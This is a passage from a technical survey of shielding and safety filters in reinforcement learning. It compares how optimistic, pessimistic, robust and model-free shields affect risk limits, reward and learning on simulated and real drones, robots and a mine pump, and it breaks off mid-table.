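A shield that observes only one branch must assume something about how the agent acts on the others. Heck and colleagues construct two shields: an optimistic one, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on the other branches, and a pessimistic one, which assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a bad state from s, over all policies. Let Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) be the same probabilities once the agent has made choice d in s. The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk,

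Σ Pr(h_k) · [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)],

where the sum runs over the steps so far, including the proposed one, and Pr(h_k) is the probability that a run follows this history up to step k. The shield permits the choice if the total is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield computes the incurred safety,

Σ Pr(h_k) · [V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)],

and permits the choice if this is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. When either shield refuses a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

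Suppose the drone tosses a fair coin between the first shortcut and the first detour. The limit is 0.2, V_min(s₀) is 0.1 and V_max(s₀) is 0.271. The incurred risk is

0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045,

which is below the budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss. The incurred safety is

0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405,

which falls short of the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The pessimistic shield therefore makes the drone take the detour.

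The right shield depends on what the drone would do in the second stage. If it would always take the detour, its total risk is 14.5% and the pessimistic shield interfered needlessly. If it would always take the shortcut, its total risk is 23.05%, which is over the limit. The optimistic shield does not prevent this because its running total stays under 0.1, reaching 0.0855 on runs that began with the shortcut and 0.09 on runs that began with the detour. The policy's true excess over the minimum risk is 0.1305, but each run's total leaves out the part that lies in the branch the run did not take.

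The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness and what Heck and colleagues call weak safety, which means that the choices so far are always consistent with some policy that meets the limit. In the five-state example, this still lets the doubly reckless agent reach the bad state every time, although the limit is one half. The pessimistic shield has strong safety and weak permissiveness. Weak permissiveness means that the shield interferes only while the choices so far are consistent with some policy that breaks the limit. In the same example, it blocks both fatal actions, although the limit would allow one.

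### Saturated shields

A designer can do better than the pessimistic shield by deciding in advance where to allow the risk. In the five-state example, one safe shield permits the fatal action in L and blocks it in R, and another does the reverse. A third kind permits it with probability up to p in L and up to 1 − p in R. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because they are safe but allowing any additional policy would make them unsafe. They prove that every Markov decision process with at least one safe policy has a saturated shield. There are usually many, and safety alone gives no reason to prefer one.

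One method for building a shield that allows some risk starts from the classical shield and a log of the agent's past choices. For each logged choice and the history that led to it, the software calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield permitted that choice in addition to those already permitted. If that risk is within the limit, the software adds the choice to the permitted set. The order of the log matters, because permitting an unimportant choice early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful choice later.

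The same procedure works without a log. An online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it, and may permit it from the next episode on. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step, instead of waiting until the episode ends, can break the guarantee. Suppose a new shield in the five-state example is used with the doubly reckless agent. If the run goes to L, the software calculates that permitting the fatal action in L alone gives a risk of 0.5, and permits it at once. If the run goes to R, it does the same for the fatal action in R. The agent therefore reaches the bad state either way. Each updated shield is safe if it stays in force for a whole episode, but here the choice of shield depends on which branch the run has taken. Updating between episodes prevents this, because the shield that permits the fatal action in L and blocks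 the one in R is already in place before the next run begins.

### How the shields compare in practice

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor, a small and a large drone-delivery grid (about 1,900 and 87,000 states), and a power-management task in which a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one whose training rewarded caution, and one that acted at random. For each shield, the table gives the remaining risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

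| Task and agent | Risk with no shield | Limit | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 0.01 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% |
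| Small drone grid, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 0; 72.2% | 0.052; 83.9% | 0; 72.2% |

In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and left a risk 48 times the limit. In the corridor, it was as strict as the classical shield. In the last two rows, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the online shield, but its design does not ensure this. The online shield stayed within the limit throughout, apart from small sampling errors in the simulations that measured the risk. Its gain over the classical shield ranged from a tenfold increase in permitted choices in the corridor to none for the random agent on the small drone grid.

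The optimistic shield did badly with agents that act at random. On the large drone grid, with a limit of 0.01, it left the random agent with a risk of 0.785. Its formula weights each step by the probability of the history so far, which soon becomes tiny for a random agent, so the running total hardly grows. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical shield allowed.

In episodes of 50 steps, the online shield answered at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In episodes of 200 steps, the rate on the small drone grid fell to about 300 a second because the shield has to store and compare longer histories.

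### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Another approach makes the agent supply the missing information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to every state, which is the highest probability of harm the agent may still incur from there. The run starts with q equal to the overall limit. With each action, the agent must also say what level α(s′) it will have in each possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

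Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from s′. Under the first condition, the agent cannot hand out more risk than it has. The second prevents it from promising a level of safety that no policy could deliver.

In the five-state example, the agent starts with q = 0.5. It can assign level 1 to L and 0 to R, since the average is 0.5, and may then take the fatal action in L but not in R. It can also do the reverse or divide the risk more evenly, but it cannot assign 1 to both. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that base their decisions only on the agent's past and current choices. Here the agent also commits to risk levels for L and R before the run branches.

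Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the current state and level stays within the limit, both during and after training. They also prove that if β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit. Both results require the exact transition probabilities of the part of the environment that matters for safety. In their Pac-Man experiment, this part has more than 100,000 states even without the coins. β must also not be lower than the true risk. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches that risk from below, so they use interval iteration, a variant that also gives upper bounds.

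Brorholt and colleagues assume less, requiring only that the possible transitions between states are known. Their software estimates the probabilities of those transitions while the agent learns. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust choice is safer but can stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. Even perfect estimates would not give this shield a guarantee for the whole run, because it does not track past risk.

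*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes ProSh, a shield that needs no model of the environment. ProSh gives the agent a budget of expected cost, where cost is a number the environment reports at each step, such as a penalty for entering a hazard. A neural network called the backup critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost that can follow each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 5, the proposal has an expected cost of 8 and the safest action has an expected cost of 2, the shield replaces the proposal with the safest action half the time.

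The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. If Δ is its largest error in any state and for any action, and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost from a starting budget x₀ is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

provided the budget is large enough, by the critic's own estimate, to be achievable. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200 times the error. If the budget is 10, an error of 0.01 raises the bound to 12 and an error of 0.1 raises it to 30. Nobody can check Δ directly in an environment with infinitely many states. The theorem also limits an average, so a policy with an expected cost of 10 may cost nothing on nine runs and 100 on the tenth. The accompanying proof that shielding need not sacrifice reward covers only deterministic environments.

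ProSh nevertheless did well on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each. On the two tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed below the threshold of 10 throughout training, and on two circling tasks it stayed below 10 after the first few steps. On the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average stayed below the threshold of 5, but the spread between runs extended above it. The only method that was consistently safe on these two tasks received almost no reward.

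## What does a shield cost in task performance and learning?

A shield can reduce an agent's performance by blocking safe actions, lowering the reward the agent earns after deployment, or giving it misleading information during training about which of its choices were good.

To measure exactly how much safe behaviour a shield blocks, experimenters must compare the actions it permits with all the actions that are safe. The full set of safe actions is known only for small models, so most experimenters count interventions instead. Krasowski and colleagues report the share of steps in which the safety mechanism changed the agent's action. Masking leaves no action to change afterwards, so there they compare the average size of the permitted action set during a run with its size at the system's resting point. These measures mix necessary and needless interference, because an agent that often attempts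 unsafe actions will often trigger even a perfect shield.

Experimenters measure the loss of reward by comparing the average return with the shield running against the return of an agent trained without one. They measure damage to learning from the training curve, looking at how many steps the agent needs to reach a given return, where the curve levels off, and how far apart runs with different random seeds end up.

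### A filter that costs no long-run reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under certain conditions, a safety filter does not limit an agent's performance, although engineers have often assumed that it must. They consider problems that allow no risk, where the goal is the highest expected return among policies that never reach a failure state.

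Let F(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. An action counts as safe if every state it can lead to lies in the maximal safe set described earlier. In these terms, a perfect filter meets two conditions for every state in that set:

1. F(s, a) is safe, whatever a is.
2. F(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the world. In the filtered MDP, the agent may propose any action, and the transition probabilities and rewards are those of the action the filter carries out:

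P_F(s, a, s′) = P(s, F(s, a), s′) and r_F(s, a) = r(s, F(s, a)).

The theorem has three parts. Training in the filtered MDP never leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. And if training produces a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, running that policy through the same filter in the original problem gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

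The proof of the last part compares two equations. In the filtered MDP, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. In the original problem the maximum runs over the safe actions only, with a in place of F(s, a). By condition 1, the filter's output is always a safe action, and by condition 2, every safe action is the output for some proposal, namely itself. The two maxima therefore range over the same options. With a discount factor below 1 each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

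Besides a perfect filter, the proof requires that every training episode start inside the maximal safe set and that the rewards, transition probabilities and filter stay the same over time. The convergence result also assumes that the algorithm still explores enough with the filter in place. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so it excludes any extra reward that an agent allowed to crash might earn. The safety rule causes that loss, which would remain with any method of enforcing it.

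### Over-cautious filters and nonzero risk limits

An over-cautious filter violates condition 2. Training inside it is still safe and can still converge, but the agent maximizes over a smaller set of actions. Suppose a robot's coarse grid closes off a gap that the robot could have driven through safely. The robot will learn the best route around the gap, but if that route takes ten seconds longer, it will lose ten seconds on every trip, however long it trains.

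When the risk limit is nonzero, a shield that uses only past and current choices cannot always be both safe and fully permissive, as the five-state example showed. The perfect filter that the theorem requires may therefore not exist.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall, or drive fast along a circle without crossing the wall. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter stop working beyond about six dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 or more, so the team trained a fallback controller and built two approximate filters around it.

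The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and approves the action only if the car comes to a stop without failing. The comparison included an agent whose episode ended at each violation and one trained by constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits expected violations. Each method had five training runs.

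The car committed no violations during training with the rollout-based filter and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than either unfiltered agent. On the goal task, both filtered agents and the unfiltered agent whose episodes were ended early finished with about the same return. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that without the filter, a car trying to go fast near a wall spends much of its training crashing, whereas the direct route on the goal task is often safe.

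These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem directly. The rollout-based filter satisfies condition 1 as long as its simulator is accurate. It was permissive enough for these two tasks, but nobody has shown that it satisfies condition 2.

### Which action gets the reward?

The theorem describes the result of learning, if it succeeds. Overrides can still make learning harder. Most algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and after an override the recorded action could be either the one the learner chose or the one the shield substituted.

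Take the earlier steering example, where only commands from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and let the return of a command u be

R(u) = 1 − (u − 0.2)²,

so that the best command is 0.2. The agent proposes 0.8, the filter projects this to 0.5, and the return is 0.91. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record what happened:

- the proposed action with the reward received: 0.8 earned 0.91
- the proposed action with a penalty for the override: 0.8 earned 0.91 minus, say, 0.1
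- the executed action: 0.5 earned 0.91
- both the penalised record for 0.8 and the record for 0.5.

Recording the proposed action without a penalty corresponds to the filtered MDP, so the theorem covers that choice. Recording the executed action more accurately describes what happened, but it can disrupt on-policy algorithms, which assume that every recorded action came from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose.

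A shield with memory complicates learning further. The water tank's shield tracks how long ago the valve last switched, so an agent that sees only the water level cannot tell whether its command to close the valve will take effect. The same command at the same level seems to have different results at different times. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the shield's state in their convergence argument. They also require that, when a shield has to pick a substitute action itself, it does so with fixed probabilities. Under these conditions, the learning problem is again an ordinary MDP.

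### Action aliasing

In the steering example, proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.5 and each earn 0.91, so the agent cannot tell from the outcome which proposal was closer to being right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "action aliasing" for this effect, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action.

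Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, and a filter can stall them. Without the filter, the slope of R at 0.8 is −2(0.8 − 0.2) = −1.2, so the agent learns to steer less. With the filter, the return is flat from 0.5 to 1, so the slope at 0.8 is zero and the agent stays there. It keeps earning 0.91, although the safe command 0.2 would earn 1.

Training can include the filter in two ways, and each loses the information at a different point. Both use a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action.

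If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions. A perfect critic would assign the same value to every proposal above 0.5, but a real one is a smooth approximation. Its slope just above 0.5 may reflect the higher returns just below, so the agent may escape the flat region by accident.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic is trained only on executed actions, and its slope of −0.6 at 0.5 is correct. To update the policy, however, the software must multiply this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. At a proposal of 0.8 that rate is zero, because a slightly smaller proposal still becomes 0.5, so the product is zero however accurate the critic is.

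When an agent has several controls, projection onto a smooth boundary removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, so the agent can still learn to move along it. At a corner where several limits meet, projection may remove the gradient in more directions, or in all of them.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. For some algorithms, training is also identical. One is A2C, which draws its actions at random and has a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. Its updates use only the probability of the proposed action, the rewards and the states, which are the same under both treatments.

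The arrangements do differ for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. Markgraf and colleagues trained it on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They did seven training runs for each setting and tested each run on ten random seeds. They also tried remedies that penalise the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, with weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives mean returns, where closer to zero is better.

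| Task | Filter in environment, no penalty | Same, penalty weight 0.1 | Same, penalty weight 2 | Filter in policy, no remedy | Filter in policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −45.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −34.2 | −48.1 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.9 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

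Without remedies, putting the filter in the environment gave better results on every task except the pendulum, where the gap was small. This fits the theory, since an imperfect critic can soften aliasing when the filter is in the environment but not when it is in the policy. With the right remedy, the policy version matched or beat the environment version. The last column somewhat overstates the policy version's performance, because it shows the best of eight settings and returns varied widely between runs. The policy version also took about 4 to 12 times as long to train, because each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem.

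Two remedies appear in that last column. The first adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training objective. In the steering example, this pushes a proposal of 0.8 towards 0.5 but no further, because the distance is zero from there on. It worked best on the obstacle course, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The second remedy trains an extra critic to predict all future penalties, so the agent also learns to avoid situations where the filter will have to act later. This worked better on the other three tasks, where good actions more often lie well inside the safe range.

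### Does shielding speed up learning or slow it down?

In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents mostly learned faster. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded agent reached it. In a task where a car had to drive around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned more quickly than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training. In a water tank task, agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of the oxygen and surfacing rules and left the score unchanged.

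A shielded agent learns faster partly because it spends its training time on behaviour it could use instead of on crashes and restarts. In the grid worlds, the agent could also submit three ranked actions. If the shield rejected all three, the agent made four updates from one step, one for each rejected action and one for the shield's substitute.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three prevented every violation, while unshielded agents still committed some after training had converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement gave the highest average return and needed the fewest interventions when agents learned from the actions they had proposed, without penalties.

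This result is surprising, since projection stays closer to the agent's proposed action. A likely reason is that projection turns every unsafe proposal into an action on the boundary of the safe set, so the agent gets a lot of experience with the boundary and little with the interior. Random replacement draws its substitutes from the whole safe set. In a balancing task the best actions tend to lie in the interior, so the extra exploration helps there. It might not help on a task whose best route runs close to an obstacle. Masking may also have been at a disadvantage, because for continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues used a simple rescaling that can exclude many safe actions.

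### Chattering on a real drone

All of these agents trained with their filter. Engineers often attach a filter to a finished controller instead, which can cause chattering, where the machine jerks back and forth because the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. They measure chattering by how quickly the control inputs change. For inputs u₀, u₁, … at intervals of δt, the measure is

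√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_{k−1})/δt‖² ).

Constant inputs score 0. A single input that goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and back in 0.1-second steps has rates of −2 and 2, so it scores √8, or about 2.8.

The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted space, so perfect tracking would have violated the constraints. The predictive filter was of the kind Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed. Some agents trained without the filter, and some of these received a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained with the filter, started every episode from a state the filter could certify, and received a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction. Each version had five training runs. The highest possible return was 250.

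| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input changes with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
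| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to an agent trained without it lowered the return from 222.1 to 200.2, about 10%, though the unfiltered flights gained part of their return by violating the constraints. Training with the filter recovered about two-thirds of that loss and more than halved the input changes. Violations during training did not quite fall to zero because the experimenters had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.

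They then trained agents for a simpler figure of eight in a more realistic simulator and flew a real drone five times with each. Out of a possible 375, the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty had a return of 263.5, and the filtered agent with α = 1 had 316.1. But an agent trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 reached 311.7, and it flew more smoothly than the filtered agent, with input changes of 144 against 200. An ordinary penalty could therefore provide most of the gain in the real drone's final performance. The filter's clearer benefit was in training, where violations fell from 14.3% of steps to 6.3%.

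The filter also takes time to compute. In the first simulator, it made each training step about five times slower. In the realistic one, where simulating the drone took most of the time, the slowdown was about 13%. Filtered agents also needed fewer steps. The plain agent took 2.5 times as many steps as the version with α = 1 to pass a return of 200.

### Why penalties for overrides sometimes help

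In principle, a penalty for overrides should not lower the best achievable return under a perfect filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an optimal agent never incurs the penalty, because it can propose the safe action directly. The penalty also restores some of the information that aliasing removes. With a weight of 1, a steering proposal of 0.8 incurs a penalty of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 and one of 0.6 incurs only 0.01, so the agent has a reason to move back towards the safe range.

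Krasowski and colleagues found that penalised records gave the highest returns and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. Their agents even outperformed the average agent without a shield. Markgraf and colleagues saw the largest gain with A2C on the pendulum. Compared with no penalty, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced the filter's interventions from 170 per test run to less than one and raised the mean return from −177 to −25.

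But with a weight of 2, the same penalty brought the pendulum's return back down to −156. A heavy penalty can outweigh the reward for the task. It can also make an agent too cautious, because random noise during exploration keeps pushing its proposed actions over the boundary, and it gets more reward by staying well away. This lowers performance most where the best safe behaviour is close to the boundary. On the obstacle course, a weight of 2 lowered A2C's return from −19 to −56 and increased the filter's interventions from 57 to 100.

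Fewer interventions do not always mean better performance. On the building-energy task, TD3 with the filter in the environment and a weight of 1 stopped triggering the filter, but its return fell from −16 to −23.

In the best-known case of a penalty going wrong, Alshiekh and colleagues used a 15-by-9 grid world where another agent circled the centre. They tested agents that proposed one action and agents that ranked three, each with and without penalties. Only the agent that ranked actions and received no penalties found the shortest path. They do not explain why. The penalty cannot be the whole cause, since the agent that proposed one action missed the shortest path even without it. Because an optimal agent would not have to incur the penalty, incomplete learning is a more likely explanation than a change in the best policy. It is sensible to tune the penalty's weight for each task and judge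 it by the task's reward without the penalty.

### Why the shield may have to stay

An agent that trains behind a shield gets little feedback about which actions are dangerous. If the shield makes a proposal of 0.8 always earn the same reward as 0.5, the agent has no incentive to avoid proposing 0.8. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must remain active after training, even if the agent was penalized for unsafe proposals, because training doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

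The drone experiments show that an agent can depend heavily on its safety filter to perform well. With α = 1, removing the filter reduced the return from 214.1 to 31.2. With α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, so the agent had learned to fly on its own under the heavier penalty. But it had not learned to fly safely, since every agent in the study broke the constraints once the filter was removed.

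The optimality theorem has the same limitation because it applies only to a policy run through the filter it trained with. Replacing that filter with a more permissive one changes what the agent does and can lower its return. In the steering example, if engineers find that commands up to 0.7 are safe and raise the filter's limit to match, an agent that proposes 0.8 will steer at 0.7 instead of 0.5. This is still safe, but the agent's return drops from 0.91 to 0.75 until it trains again.

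## What happens when the shield's model of the environment is wrong?

As with the water tank, a classical shield's correctness proof no longer applies once the environment does something the model excludes. In one standard test problem, a mine pump must switch on after the water gets high and switch off after methane appears, because pumping in methane risks an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, every action breaks one of the two rules. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, the shield's behaviour is undefined from then on.

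### Which errors a shield can detect

If the model lists the possible next states, a single observation outside the list shows that the model is wrong, but it may come too late to prevent a failure. Suppose the agent opens the tank's valve at 93 litres, the inflow is 3 litres a second and nobody draws water. After one second the level is 96, a rise that the model excludes. The valve must stay open for two more seconds, which would take the level to 102 in a tank that holds 100.

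Wrong probabilities are harder to detect. If the model gives an action a 1% chance of a crash and the true chance is 3%, no single crash contradicts the model. Even three crashes in 100 attempts, where the model predicts one on average, could easily be due to chance. Better evidence requires more attempts, which lead to more crashes.

A shield can detect a state missing from its model only if its inputs can represent that state. The mine has sensors for both water and methane, so the forbidden combination appears in the shield's inputs as soon as it occurs. A shield with no methane sensor would keep the pump running without any sign of trouble.

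Noisy or delayed observations can go undetected because a wrong reading often looks like a normal one. For example, the car approaching a cliff at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop. If its distance readings arrive half a second late, the car is 30 metres from the edge when the filter receives a reading of 40, yet each reading fits the model. A designer who knows the longest possible delay can allow for it, here by requiring full braking at a reading of 50 metres, or 52 if the sensor can also be wrong by 2 metres. This makes the filter more cautious on every approach. When sensors show only part of the state, a shield can track every state that fits the observations so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) notes that guarantees under partial observation require knowledge of which transitions are possible.

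How another agent can break the guarantee depends on the type of model. A game model lets the agent make any listed move at any time, so only an unlisted move can break the guarantee, and the shield can detect such a move. A probabilistic model instead assumes that each move occurs with a fixed frequency. In one Pacman test, the ghost heads for Pacman with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks another direction at random. A ghost that always chased Pacman would be far more dangerous, but the model would still include every move it made, so no single move would show that the model was wrong.

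### Guarding against a range of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that works without exact transition probabilities. The software samples every action in every state many times in a simulator and computes an interval for each probability. If an action led to a crash in 10 of 100 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. With 100 crashes in 1,000 samples, it narrows to about 8% to 12%.

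The shield extends the risk-budget method described earlier, in which the agent assigns a risk level α(s′) to each possible next state. The levels must now fit the remaining budget q under the worst probabilities in the learned set 𝒫(s, a):

max over μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.

With a crash limit of 15%, the action in the example would be too risky after 100 samples but could be permitted after 1,000.

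If the learned set contains the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits breaks the specification with probability at most p, both during and after training. If there are ψ intervals and each is wrong with probability at most τ, the chance that the set does not contain the true probabilities is at most ψτ, which the experiments kept at 5%. The procedure therefore has at least a 95% chance of producing a shield whose limit holds. In the remaining cases, the theorem gives no limit. The proof also allows the probabilities to change from step to step within the set, so it covers an opponent whose habits change, as long as the set is wide enough to include them.

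Safety thus tolerates any learning error that the intervals cover, but the agent may earn less reward. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any in the set, where total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. Let κ be the margin by which some policy can beat the safety limit even in the worst case, and H a bound on the expected time until a run either fails or becomes permanently safe. If the total reward always lies between −B and B and the shield's risk bounds are exact, the best permitted policy earns at most

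2B · ηH/(κ + ηH)

less than the best safe policy. With κ = 0.1 and H = 10, an error of η = 0.001 limits the loss to about 0.18B. An error of 0.01 limits it only to B, half the range of possible returns. The result also requires the learned model to have the same possible transitions as the real environment.

No amount of sampling can prove that a transition never happens. The designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible one. If that minimum is 5% and an action has led to the same next state 72 times in a row, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the action has no other outcome. The samples can still miss a transition that is rarer than the assumed minimum.

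Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They used 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and three random seeds. The robust shields met the safety requirement throughout, and their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities as the number of samples grew. A shield that used only the most likely value of each probability often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement with small and medium samples. On slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

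Each safety measurement used 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes will complete 15 without a failure about one time in five, so the theorem is better evidence than the tests that a policy meets a limit as strict as the 95% required in Pacman.

### Learning the model while acting

Trying every action in every state is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. Brorholt and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities from the agent's own experience and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

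Exploration now conflicts with safety, because a cautious shield can keep the agent from collecting the data that would show a blocked action is safe. The agent therefore chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of its steps, which leaves about five steps unprotected in a 100-step episode. When no action meets the risk limit of 5% over the next 100 steps, the shield permits any action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. This fallback rule applies to most decisions before the first update.

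The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each setting. In most tasks, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities, while unshielded agents generally committed more. Shielding sometimes reduced reward substantially. In one task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. After training, the unshielded agent earned an average reward of 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the true probabilities, the shielded agent earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, whose intervals carry no statistical guarantee, it earned 8.27 and crashed in 3.9%. A version of the adaptive shield with statistically guaranteed intervals reduced crashes to 0.0%, but its agent earned −2.56.

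The adaptive shield did less well in a task where an aircraft must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. Learning how the other plane moves took more data than learning about fixed obstacles, so the shield kept using its fallback rule. Caution also reduced safety, because the agent had flown its first route often and the narrow intervals for that route made it look safer than better routes with little data.

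Updating more often did not solve the problem. In a task where an ant has to get around a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a mean reward of −10.74 and an unsafe rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.27 and 4.5% when updating every 1,000. The early updates used less data, so the agent probably committed to a poor route sooner.

### Rewriting the specification

Better probabilities do not help if the model excludes something that can happen. Specification repair, the method mentioned earlier for assumptions that change at run time, is meant for this case. When an observation contradicts an assumption, the software pauses the agent and does the following:

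1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether any strategy can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If none can, it weakens the guarantees until one can.
4. It builds a new shield from the result.

In the mine, the software drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. No strategy can then obey both the rule to pump after high water and the rule not to pump in methane, so the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only when there is no methane. This choice depends on a human judgement that pumping in methane is the greater danger. Engineers can read a log of the changes afterwards, but no human approves the repair while the system is running, so they need to settle such priorities in advance.

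The repaired specification is always achievable from the current state, but it may be weaker than the original. If every stronger repair fails, the procedure can end with a guarantee that is always true and so rules out no behavior.

The agents trained in an environment that obeyed the assumptions and were then tested in one that did not. In the mine, high water and methane could now occur at the same time. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen now ran out twice as fast once it fell to 48 units. Each mine agent had ten training runs, and each *Seaquest* agent had five.

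| Task and controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Mean return after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, learned agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Mine, learned agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
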